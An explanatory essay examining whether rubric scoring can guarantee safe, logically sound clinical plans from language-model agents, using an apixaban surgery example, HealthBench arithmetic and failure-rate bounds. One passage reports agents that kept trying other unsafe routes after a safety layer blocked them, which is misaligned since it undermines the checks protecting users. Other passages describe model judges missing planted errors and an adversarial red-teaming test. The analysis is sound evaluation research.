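# Can rubric scoring guarantee that clinical plans written by language models are safe and logically sound?

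## Clinical plans written by language models, and how rubrics score them

Rubric scoring means grading open-ended work against a written list of criteria. Teachers have long marked essays this way, and in the last few years AI developers have used it to grade text that language models write. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to produce more of it. A computer can check the answer to a sum against a key, but there is no key for a page of medical advice, because correct advice can be worded in many ways and mostly correct advice can still contain a dangerous error.

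Some medical systems now score their own drafts against a rubric before a clinician sees them. *SURGENT* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a surgical planner of this kind and states that "the rubric guarantees safety and logical soundness". That is a strong claim for a list of criteria, and judging it requires some knowledge of what the criteria are, who writes them and how the points add up.

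### Agents and clinical plans

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools, such as a patient-record system or a literature search. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 76% had a full mechanism for drawing on outside knowledge, but about 59% had no treatment planning or prescribing at all. Agents that write plans were therefore a minority until recently, and the evidence on them is limited.

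A clinical plan is an ordered set of steps proposed for one patient, such as tests, drugs, doses, operative steps and follow-up. In a few specialties, most of the plan is numerical. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (2025) compared an agent's radiation plans for 41 patients with human planners' plans and found them equivalent on the main dose measures, such as how well the beam covered the target, which software can compute. But most surgical and treatment plans are prose, and no instrument can directly measure whether they are safe.

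A language model might write a plan for a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day and is due to have keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder. The plan lists the blood tests, the anaesthetic, the operative steps in a sensible order and a follow-up visit. It calls for "bleeding control" throughout but doesn't specify when the patient should stop taking apixaban.

Real guidance covers this invented patient's case. The American College of Chest Physicians suggests stopping apixaban one to two days before a planned operation, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. It suggests restarting about 24 hours after surgery with a low or moderate risk of bleeding, and 48 to 72 hours after high-risk surgery. *Perioperative Management of Patients Taking Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (2024), a review in JAMA, puts gallbladder removal in the low-to-moderate group, in which patients stop apixaban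 one day before surgery and restart one day after. "One day" here means a whole day without the drug. For the shorter of its two apixaban intervals, the American Heart Association's *Novel Oral Anticoagulants (NOACS) Peri-Operative Management* puts the last dose two days before surgery, so the patient skips both doses the day before and takes none on the day itself. For an operation on Thursday, the patient therefore takes the last tablet on Tuesday evening and restarts on Friday if the bleeding is under control.

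Not every hospital would agree. *Elective Surgery in Adults on DOACs (Direct Oral Anticoagulants)* (Robson and Hoskins, 2026), a guideline for an English hospital trust, classes any general surgery missing from its lower-risk lists as high-risk. Gallbladder removal isn't on those lists, so the patient would have to wait at least 48 hours after the operation before resuming the full dose. Under the guideline, the stopping date should also take into account the patient's current kidney function, which affects how quickly the drug leaves the body. The correct break may therefore be one day or longer, depending on the hospital and the patient's kidney function. A plan with no stopping date is wrong under all of these documents.

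The omission matters because stopping the drug too late can cause bleeding, while stopping too early or for too long can cause clots. According to the JAMA review, major bleeding occurs in 1% to 2% of patients with the standard interruption, and clots occur in 0.2% to 0.4%. Among patients on these drugs who need urgent or emergency surgery, bleeding rates reach 23%. Emergency patients are sicker to begin with, so the drug can't account for the whole difference, but the gap helps explain why surgeons care about when the drug is stopped.

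### The parts of a rubric

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing what a model produces. It says the criteria should be organised, independent of each other, and written in ordinary language that lets different assessors check each one and reach the same verdict. Some rubrics score each criterion on a scale, while others reduce it to a yes-or-no question, which leaves less room for interpretation.

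Someone then has to decide whether the plan meets each criterion. A physician could do this, but not for tens of thousands of answers every time a developer changes the software, so the usual substitute is a model judge. This is a second language model, or sometimes the same one, that receives the answer and a criterion and returns a verdict. Finally, a formula called the scoring function turns all the verdicts into one number, and the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of criteria.

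### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubric belongs to HealthBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases for comparing models) that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, some with lay people and some with professionals, and the model being tested answers the last message in each. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scores the answers against these criteria, although it is now several versions behind the models it scores.

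Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward things a good answer should contain, and negative points punish things it should not. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the formula:

score = (points of all the criteria the answer meets, positive and negative) ÷ (sum of the positive points only)

HealthBench contains conversational replies, so the gallbladder plan is not one of its cases. A small rubric in the same style, with invented criteria and points, shows how the scoring arithmetic works.

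| Criterion | Points | Met by the plan? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| States when the patient takes the last dose of apixaban before surgery | +10 | No | 0 |
| Includes control of bleeding during the operation | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Tells the patient to keep taking apixaban up to the operation | −8 | No | 0 |

The plan earns 6 of 16 possible points, a score of 0.375. If it had told the patient to keep taking the tablets until the morning of surgery, it would also have met the third criterion and earned 6 − 8 = −2 points, or −0.125. In the version that Ravichandran and colleagues give, a last step raises any negative result to zero. Gumus (2026) does the same in *EvidenceAgentBench*, with a formula modelled on HealthBench's.

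The plan that leaves out stopping the tablets scores well above the plainly wrong one, but a patient who isn't told to stop will probably keep taking them, so both patients may arrive in theatre with the drug in their blood. A physician can close that gap by adding a criterion that deducts points for the omission. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. The rubric gives 10 points for immediately telling the clinician to call for help and deducts 10 for failing to. The reply they graded advised fluids (+7) but not calling for help (−10), and it gave no specific dose of clotting factor (0 out of 8), so it scored −3 out of 25.

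Someone also has to decide how many points each criterion is worth. *GAPS* (2025), which builds its own rubrics from published guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another. The objection seems fair, because one person judges whether a plan loses ten points or three for a missing stopping date, and the final score doesn't show that judgement.

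OpenAI released a harder benchmark, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Its 525 cases come from conversations between clinicians and models, again with physician-written rubrics for each case, and it adjusts scores for length because longer answers can sway an automated judge, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. OpenAI said at the launch that GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians on it even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. By June the company was using both this benchmark and the original to measure GPT-5.5 Instant, as OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. The newer benchmark is closer to clinical work, but it still scores the next reply in a conversation.

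### Comparing models, choosing plans, training

HealthBench uses its rubrics to compare models. Ravichandran and colleagues report scores on its 1,000 hardest conversations of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.68 for their own company's assistant. Differences of that size are useful to a buyer or a developer, even allowing for possible bias in a company's test of its own product.

A planning system can also use a rubric for a single patient. The agent writes several drafts, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the best one or accepts any draft above some threshold. A clinician sees the plan only after this step, if at all. The last use is in training, where the developer adjusts a model to produce answers the rubric scores highly. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, this way and tested it on HealthBench.

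A rubric can be accurate enough to rank models but not to approve individual plans. If the judge wrongly gives full marks to one reply among 5,000, the model's average rises by 0.0002 at most. If it makes such mistakes at about the same rate for every model, the ranking barely changes. But if the same judge decides which plans go forward and wrongly passes one in fifty, each of those errors leaves a patient with a faulty plan, even if the other forty-nine were scored correctly.

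A ranking also needs only relative scores. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, to test software that turns recorded consultations into notes. To check the rubrics, a clinician looked at three to five notes for each case and picked the best and the worst. A rubric counted as valid only if, over three scoring runs, the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created, 3,060 passed. This is a sensible test for a tool meant to show whether one version of the software is better than another. But a rubric can pass whether it gives 60% or 95% to a note that falls between the best and the worst and is well written and complete except for one dangerous gap.

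Rubric scoring is also hard to apply to new patients. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria could read each conversation and decide what mattered in it. A new gallbladder patient has no such rubric, and a surgeon would have to do much of the planning to write one.

### Generic, case-specific and model-written rubrics

A system that scores plans for new patients can avoid this problem by using one generic rubric for everybody. SURGENT does this, with a safety criterion that covers sterile procedures and the control of bleeding and infection. A generic rubric is always available and takes almost no effort to apply, but it can't include an item on apixaban, because most patients don't take it.

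A rubric can also be a template, with fixed criteria whose details change for each question. Gumus wrote one list of eight positive criteria and five penalties for questions about medical evidence, and a script filled in the details for each of 65 questions. Even a fixed list needs testing. When Gumus gave the judge an empty answer, it treated the answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions and marked the penalty for refusing as met. Gumus fixed this by rewording the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

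Rubrics written for a single case seem to be worth the effort when someone has the resources to write them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model judges were better at telling good answers from bad ones with human-written rubrics for the specific question than with coarser rubrics or no rubric.

A language model can write the case-specific rubric for roughly a thousandth of what a clinician costs, according to Shah and colleagues, who used OpenAI's o3. In their later experiments, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's rubric on how to rank the notes about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. They point out that this was partly because the notes had become so good that there was little left to rank. In *RubricRAG*, models given no examples wrote broadly sensible criteria, but most were generic and under-specified. A later method from Tkachenko and colleagues generates several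 rubrics, keeps the one that best separates example answers, then adds missing criteria and prunes weak ones. Across five benchmarks, its scores were 9% closer to those from expert rubrics than the best rival method's were, but a rubric can match expert scores more closely on average and still omit criteria.

*RubricArmor* (2026) describes two ways in which a model-written rubric can let a bad answer pass, and the apixaban plan could pass in either way. The model may omit an essential criterion, such as whether the plan gives a date for stopping apixaban. Or it may include the criterion but word it too loosely. If the criterion were "Manages the bleeding risk from blood thinners", a lenient judge could decide that a promise of "bleeding control" meets it.

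## What a guarantee of safety and logical soundness would require

A loosely worded criterion is one of several ways an unsafe plan can pass a rubric. How much these failures matter depends on what "guarantees" means. Shi and colleagues don't define the word, and a reader could take it in at least three ways, which require very different evidence.

### Proof, bound and average

The strongest guarantee is a proof that no unsafe plan can pass. It would cover every plan the system could write for any patient, including untested plans. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety for agents, and found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. They also point out that passing a check gives false assurance if the written safety rule is wrong.

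A statistical bound is weaker than a guarantee that every passing plan is safe. A developer might say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the plans that pass are unsafe. Some unsafe plans could still pass, and the bound applies only to patients and plans like those in the test.

Shi and colleagues offer evidence that plans get better on average, which is weaker still. When they removed SURGENT's planner, which contains the rubric, its feasibility score fell from 9.33 to 8.90, and the share of steps that follow guidelines fell from 95.3% to 92.8%. But the planner also searches through drafts and picks which specialist agents work on the case, so the comparison can't isolate the rubric's contribution. The feasibility scores came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the paper reports no newer grader.

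The average score can also rise while some plans become more dangerous. Suppose a change to the system raises the scores of 98 plans out of 100 by half a point each, but introduces a fatal drug interaction into the other two, lowering their scores by four points each. The average still rises by 0.41 points.

### Safe for this patient

A plan is safe if its expected harm to the patient is low. Expected harm is the sum of each bad outcome's probability multiplied by its severity. It can't be zero, because some patients bleed seriously even when they pause a blood thinner on schedule. A good or bad outcome therefore doesn't prove that a plan was safe or unsafe.

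Evaluators can't determine a plan's expected harm from its text alone, so they measure a proxy, such as adherence to a protocol. In *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had two surgeons turn an existing gastric bypass protocol into explicit rules about which steps a plan needs and in what order. They say that a plan that satisfies every rule stays above an encoded "safety floor", but they don't claim that it is the best plan.

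The apixaban case shows how poorly adherence to a rubric can reflect safety. Pfizer, which markets the drug as Eliquis, tells prescribers to stop it at least 48 hours before planned surgery with a moderate or high risk of significant bleeding. A last tablet on Tuesday evening is only about 36 hours before an operation on Thursday morning. That fits the schedule in the JAMA review but breaks Pfizer's instruction if the surgeon classes the bleeding risk as moderate. A rubric based on the review could therefore pass a plan that a rubric based on Pfizer's instruction would fail, even though the patient's risk is the same.

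A plan can also follow the 48-hour rule and still be dangerous. If it calls for a spinal anaesthetic, the patient should stop the drug 72 hours ahead, according to Drugs.com's *How do I stop and start Eliquis for surgery?*. The US label from the FDA (2014) has a boxed warning about bleeding around the spine. A rubric that checks only whether the patient stops 48 hours ahead would pass a plan that gives a spinal anaesthetic too soon. Requiring the longest break for every patient wouldn't solve this, because longer breaks increase the risk of clots.

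Plausibility, or how right a plan looks to a reader, is a worse substitute. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that high coverage of the expected content can make an incorrect answer "appear expert-aligned". The apixaban plan has this problem because it looks complete apart from the stopping date.

A high rubric score doesn't show that an answer is safe either. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to medical questions written by OpenAI's o3, inserted one clinical error into each, and scored both versions against the same rubric. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in about 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Ties were still the most common result on HealthBench when the newer Gemini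 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 graded the answers.

### Valid plans and sound plans

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. By analogy, a clinical plan is valid if its steps follow from the facts it states about the patient, and sound if those facts are also true.

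Suppose that, according to the record, the gallbladder patient stopped taking apixaban last year. A plan with no stopping date is then valid, because there is nothing to stop. If the patient still takes the drug, the plan is unsound, but rereading it won't reveal the problem. Someone has to ask the patient or check the pharmacy's records. A plan can also correctly state that the patient takes apixaban but be invalid because it schedules the restart for the day before the operation.

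SURGENT's criterion for logic measures whether the steps respect their "temporal dependencies", meaning that each step comes after those it depends on. This is one part of validity, so a plan could get full marks on it and still rely on a false medication list.

Soundness is also harder to check in medical reasoning than in deductive logic, where adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. A plan to operate on Thursday on a patient who has gallstones and is fit for an anaesthetic looks reasonable until someone adds that the patient takes the anticoagulant apixaban. The facts behind a plan therefore have to be complete enough as well as true, and a judge can't establish that from the plan alone.

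### Five premises

For a rubric to guarantee that patients receive only safe and logically sound care, all of these would have to hold:

1. Coverage: every unsafe or illogical plan breaks at least one criterion.
2. Detection: the judge marks every break.
3. Enforcement: every marked break stops the plan.
4. Selection: coverage, detection and enforcement hold for the plans that search or training selects, as well as for ordinary drafts.
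5. Record and execution: the patient record is true, and the staff and the patient carry out the plan as written.

The selection premise is strictly redundant, since "every plan" already includes the selected ones. It is listed separately because developers estimate the other rates from samples, and a system that searches for high scores may produce plans unlike those in the sample. The apixaban plan can get through if any one of the five premises fails.

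Coverage fails with a generic rubric like SURGENT's. The judge makes no mistake, because no criterion mentions blood thinners.

In a detection failure, the rubric asks for the date of the last dose, but the judge accepts "bleeding control throughout" as an answer. A judge can also identify an error and still pass the work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reviewed 40 explanations from model judges that had called a faulty piece of work safe. Nine of the explanations noted that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

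Enforcement can fail if the system chooses a draft only by its total score. The judge may correctly mark a missing date and deduct ten points, but if the plan still scores higher than every other draft, the system will accept it despite the recorded error.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts can select an error that the judge misses, even if the judge catches every omission in ordinary drafts. Suppose ordinary drafts either give the date or don't mention apixaban at all, and the agent writes 1,000 drafts for one patient. One says "anticoagulation managed per protocol" instead of giving the date, and the judge, which has never seen that phrase before, accepts it. That draft is also shorter than the ones that give the dates, so it gains a point for conciseness and gets the highest score.

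The last premise can fail even if the rubric and the judge are perfect. A cardiologist at another hospital may have prescribed the apixaban, so the record doesn't list it. Or the plan may give the right date for stopping the drug, but the patient takes Wednesday's tablets out of habit. Surgeons also depart from plans. In keyhole gallbladder surgery, they are supposed to confirm certain anatomy, known as the Critical View of Safety, before they cut the duct that drains the gallbladder. Li and colleagues cite studies that found low compliance with this standard, despite wide support for it.

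A useful guarantee would also have to limit false alarms, which the five premises don't address. A system that rejects every plan meets all the requirements about unsafe plans but helps nobody, and patients can come to harm when they don't receive a plan. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-transaction agents running on GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A safety layer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they kept trying other unsafe routes. The reviewers rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one study outside medicine.

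### How many unsafe plans get through

The premises on coverage, detection and enforcement all say "every", and real systems will fall short of that. A simple model shows what the shortfall costs. Let u be the share of all plans that are unsafe before any check, and let c, d and e be the rates of coverage, detection and enforcement. The check stops an unsafe plan only if the plan breaks a criterion, the judge marks the break, and the mark has an effect. That happens for a share c × d × e of the unsafe plans, so

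share of all plans that are unsafe and pass = u(1 − c d e)

As an invented example, suppose that 2% of plans are unsafe, the rubric covers 90% of those, and every marked violation stops the plan. The detection rate can come from a real study, though not one of plans. Ghafouri put 416 known errors, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test, into correct work by agents in a simulated record system, and a majority vote of six model judges caught 87% of them. The judges were Qwen3 8B and 32B, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, all released in 2025. The study tested none of the leading closed models.

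The result is 0.02 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.87 × 1), or about 0.43% of all plans. Changing one number at a time shows where the unsafe plans come from.

| Illustrative case | c | d | e | Unsafe plans that pass, per 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Starting case | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1 | 43 |
| Perfect coverage | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 26 |
| Perfect judge | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Half of the marked violations stop the plan | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 122 |
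| Judge at its weakest type of error | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 | 137 |

The starting case removes more than three-quarters of the unsafe plans, which is a real improvement but far from a guarantee. To get down to one unsafe plan in 10,000, the product of the three rates would have to reach 99.5%. That is impossible with a rubric that covers 90% of unsafe plans, even if the judge is perfect.

Multiplying the rates treats them as independent. It assumes that the judge is equally likely to catch a violation in any kind of unsafe plan, and that violations in this system are about as easy to spot as the errors in Ghafouri's test. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. The majority vote caught every wrong dose but only 35% of misreported values, the basis for the last row. If a planner's mistakes are mostly misreported values, the 87% is far too high.

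Assuming independence is even riskier when a developer adds more judges. Two judges that each catch 87% of violations would together miss only 1.7% if their mistakes were independent. Ghafouri measured how much more often judges flagged faulty work than the correct original. The gap was 0.81 for the best single judge and only about 0.85 for all six combined, because the judges largely missed the same errors.

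### What a clean test can show

A developer could skip the model and count failures directly. If clinicians examine n plans that passed the rubric and find none unsafe, the true failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives its plausible upper limit.

If each plan has a chance p of being unsafe, the chance of finding no unsafe plans in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for samples of more than 30.

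SURGENT's dataset has 530 patient records. If clinicians had checked one passed plan for each and found all of them safe, the bound would be 3/530, or just under 0.6%. A system with the 0.43% pass-through rate from the illustration would produce 530 safe plans in a row about one time in ten. Bounding the rate at one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 plans, all found safe. At ten minutes a plan, checking them would take clinicians about 5,000 hours.

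The bound also depends on how well reviewers detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients took part. If the reviewers catch only 87% of unsafe plans, the bound from 530 clean cases rises to about 0.65%. If the reviewer is the same model judge that passed the plans, a clean result is almost no evidence that the plans are safe, because the judge has already approved all of them.

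The test cases also have to resemble the ones the system will meet in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this a condition for drawing any conclusion about real use from a safety test, along with a large enough sample and evidence that success extends beyond the particular test items. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method for evaluating AI systems, found no failures among 20 components. That put the upper limit on the failure rate at 13.9%, but the paper states that the result is no guarantee for kinds of component it didn't sample. Similarly, 30,000 clean plans for healthy adults would be little evidence about plans for patients with failing kidneys.

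### Claims a rubric's defenders could make

No check in medicine meets the strongest standard. Surgeons overlook drug interactions, and pharmacists sometimes approve the wrong dose. It would be unreasonable to require proof for rubric scoring when nobody requires it for a pharmacist's checks.

But medicine doesn't usually describe such checks as guarantees. Kaur writes that early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety, until failures such as thalidomide led to larger, planned trials, whose size determines what researchers can conclude from them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists now use the rule of three, under regulatory requirements, to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no one in a trial had.

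A rubric's defenders could claim, for example, that clinicians who hadn't seen the scores examined 3,000 plans for planned gallbladder surgery that had passed the rubric and found none unsafe, so the rate of unsafe plans among those that pass is probably below one in 1,000 for such patients. The claim would be useful only if they also named the model versions and defined "unsafe".

They could also make a comparative claim, that the system lets through fewer unsafe plans with the rubric than without it. Testing this takes far fewer plans. At the illustrative rates of 2% without the rubric and 0.43% with it, a trial with roughly 800 plans in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shi and colleagues' 530 records aren't far short of that, but the paper reports average scores and doesn't count unsafe plans.

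## Adding up the scores: how a plan that fails on safety can still win

SURGENT also uses a single total to choose a patient's plan. Its planner scores each draft on five criteria, adds up the points and keeps the drafts with the highest totals. A draft can lose every safety point and still win if it does well enough on the other criteria.

### SURGENT's rubric and search

Shi and colleagues divide one point among the five criteria.

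| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The plan addresses the main aim of the operation | 0.30 |
| Safety | Sterile procedures, control of bleeding and infection | 0.25 |
| Logical order | Each step comes after those it depends on | 0.20 |
| Operability | The steps are concrete and feasible | 0.15 |
| Conciseness | The instructions are clear and brief | 0.10 |

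The printed formula doesn't quite match this list. It multiplies each criterion's score by a weight, and the weights sum to 1, but each score is already capped at the maximum in the table. A weighted average can't exceed its largest item, so no plan could score above 0.30, although the paper's stated scale runs from 0 to 1. If the weights are the same five numbers as the maximums, a perfect plan scores only 0.225. The sensible reading is that the maximums are points and the total is the sum of the scores.

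The planner uses beam search, which builds candidates step by step and keeps only the best few at each stage. A language model proposes five possible first steps, a model judge scores them as one-step plans, and the planner keeps the best two. The language model then proposes five continuations for each of those, which makes ten two-step plans, and the planner again keeps the best two. After a third round, the planner has scored 25 drafts and returns the three-step plan with the highest score.

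Scoring unfinished plans can put preparatory steps at a disadvantage. "Take the last apixaban tablet on Tuesday evening" is a good first step for the gallbladder patient, but on its own it does little for the main aim of the operation, which carries the most points. It could easily score lower than "remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery under sterile conditions". Each later round adds its step to the end of the plan, so the apixaban instruction could then appear only after the operation. A single step could mention both, but the steps may be very short. Shi and colleagues report that the planning stage produces about 150 tokens (word fragments). If that figure covers the whole search, the 25 proposals average about six tokens each.

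### 0.75 beats 0.74

Suppose the search has produced two finished plans for the gallbladder patient. The first is detailed and well ordered but leaves out stopping apixaban. Suppose also that the judge detects the omission and gives the plan zero for safety, though it might not, since the safety criterion doesn't mention blood thinners. The second plan gives the correct dates but is vaguer about the operation.

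| Criterion | Detailed plan, apixaban omitted | Safe but vaguer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.25 |
| Logical order | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Operability | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Conciseness | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The planner returns the plan that omits apixaban, because the safe plan lost slightly more points for being vague than the other plan lost for being unsafe. This kind of scoring is called compensatory, because strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another.

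The result is so close that it depends on how the formula is read. If SURGENT's software does multiply by the same five numbers again, the criteria with larger numbers gain influence. Safety then accounts for about 28% of the achievable total instead of 25%, and conciseness for about 4% instead of 10%. The safe plan would win by 0.179 to 0.163. But if that plan had earned 0.19 for task alignment instead of 0.25, it would lose under both readings.

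Giving safety more weight would help, but a plan with full safety points is certain to beat a plan with none only if safety makes up more than half of the total score. In SURGENT it makes up a quarter. If safety is worth w out of 1, a plan with no safety points can still score up to 1 − w, while a plan with full safety points might score only w.

Compensation can also happen within a single criterion. SURGENT gives one score for all aspects of safety, so a judge might give the detailed plan 0.18 for its excellent sterile technique and infection control. Its total would then be 0.93, and a rule rejecting plans that score zero for safety wouldn't exclude it.

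The search has no pass mark either. It returns the highest-scoring of the last ten drafts, however low that score is. If all ten omit the apixaban instruction, the patient gets an unsafe plan.

Adding a pass mark wouldn't fix the scoring. A pass mark of 0.80 would reject both plans in the table, including the safe one. It would also accept a plan with full marks on the other four criteria and only 0.05 out of 0.25 for safety.

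It is often reasonable to let a plan's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. A surgeon might accept a longer plan in return for clearer steps, or a slightly higher risk of infection in return for a better repair. But a weighted sum lets strengths compensate for every kind of failure, including those that no surgeon would accept whatever the benefit.

SURGENT has two more chances to correct the plan. After its specialist agents have added their advice, a reflection step checks the combined output for consistency, safety and completeness, and revises it. A clinician then reviews the result and can correct it. Either step could add the missing instruction, so it would be unfair to judge the whole system by its search alone. But the paper attributes the guarantee to the rubric, not to these checks. The summary the clinician reviews is also based on the winning plan and doesn't include the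 safer draft that lost by 0.01.

### What the tests of SURGENT measured

In Shi and colleagues' tests on the 530 patient records, SURGENT beat every rival on seven of eight measures. The planner seems to have contributed less to this than the other parts did. Removing it lowered the feasibility score by 0.43 points, compared with 1.09 for the memory that retrieves patient records and 1.46 for the specialist agents. Without the planner, SURGENT still scored 8.90, slightly above its best rival, ColaCare, at 8.86.

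Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the rubric's effect. They limited the search to one round, in which the planner still chooses among proposals by score but doesn't build a longer plan. The system then found 90.1% of the diagnoses on a reference list, compared with 90.2% with no planner and 93.1% with three rounds. Choosing by score in one round brought no visible gain. This is weak evidence about safety, because finding diagnoses isn't the same as writing safe plans.

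The feasibility score has the same weakness as the rubric. GPT-4o rates each plan from 0 to 1 for personalisation, rationality and safety, and the default formula averages the three ratings. A zero for safety means "unacceptable risks present", but a plan with that rating and full marks for the rest still scores 0.67. The results seem to be reported on a ten-point scale, where this plan would score 6.7. That is higher than the 6.57 average for plans that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote with a simple prompt.

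We can therefore infer little from the full system's average of 9.33 about how many plans were unsafe. That average could come from a set in which no plan got zero for safety and the ratings were slightly imperfect throughout, or from one in which a fifth of the plans got zero for safety and everything else was perfect (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6.67 ≈ 9.33).

The score for guideline adherence counts only the steps a plan contains, so a missing step can't lower it. The detailed gallbladder plan could score 100% if every step it contains is correct.

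Five human experts gave the specialist agents 4.65 out of 5 for realistic clinical judgement and 4.70 for collaboration. Five experts also read case analyses for 20 patients and gave them 4.68 for comprehensiveness and 4.69 for accuracy. These high scores support the claim that the system's reasoning looks clinically sensible, but the experts didn't rate plans as safe or unsafe.

Shi and colleagues didn't test the rubric on its own. They could have chosen one of each patient's final ten drafts at random and one by score, then asked clinicians who didn't know which was which to count the unsafe plans. They also didn't plant unsafe plans among the drafts to see whether the rubric would reject them. For example, deleting the stopping date from a good plan would show whether its score falls enough for a safe plan to outscore it. They used DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the underlying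 models and reported no results with newer ones.

### Subtracting points

HealthBench can subtract points for dangerous advice, but each penalty is finite, so points earned elsewhere can offset it. Suppose a rubric has 60 positive points. An answer that earns 50 of them and incurs a 10-point penalty for dangerous advice scores 40/60, or 0.67. A harmless answer that earns 35 points scores 0.58 and ranks lower.

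*CLR-voyance* (2026) has a similar problem with its scoring for hospital decision support. It instructs a language model to write criteria on the same point scale as HealthBench's, and notes that penalties matter especially in clinical settings. Its examples include −5 points for mentioning a wrong medication and +7 for mentioning a precaution, so an answer that did both would gain a net two points.

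A model's overall score also depends on whether a single answer can score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues give a version of HealthBench's formula that stops each answer's score at zero. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) instead says that the official method lets a single conversation score below zero and limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1. If a model scores 0.9 on one conversation and −0.5 on another, its average is 0.45 when each score stops at zero and 0.20 when it doesn't. Stopping each score at zero makes a dangerous answer with a negative total count the same as an empty one. Allowing negative scores avoids this, but good answers to other patients can still offset the dangerous one.

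### High averages with complete failures

A test of eleven models shows that an average score can reveal little about the worst answers. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues gave the models 690 medical scenarios designed to provoke mistakes, for example by leaving out context or adding conflicting details. GPT-5 scored the answers on seven dimensions, and human reviewers checked about 10% of them, including all the high-risk scenarios.

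| Model | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| CALM v3 | 0.926 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the highest averages but scored zero on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model with a lower average, never scored below 0.53. One zero among 690 otherwise perfect answers lowers the average by only about 0.0014.

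All nine authors work at John Snow Labs, which sells language models for healthcare and so has a commercial interest in how general-purpose models compare with specialised ones. The paper doesn't name the maker of X-BAI, the model that came first. The lowest score is also fragile, since it can depend on a single answer. These are reasons for some caution about the ranking of the models, but they don't affect the point about averages, which follows from the arithmetic. The study includes no models from 2026.

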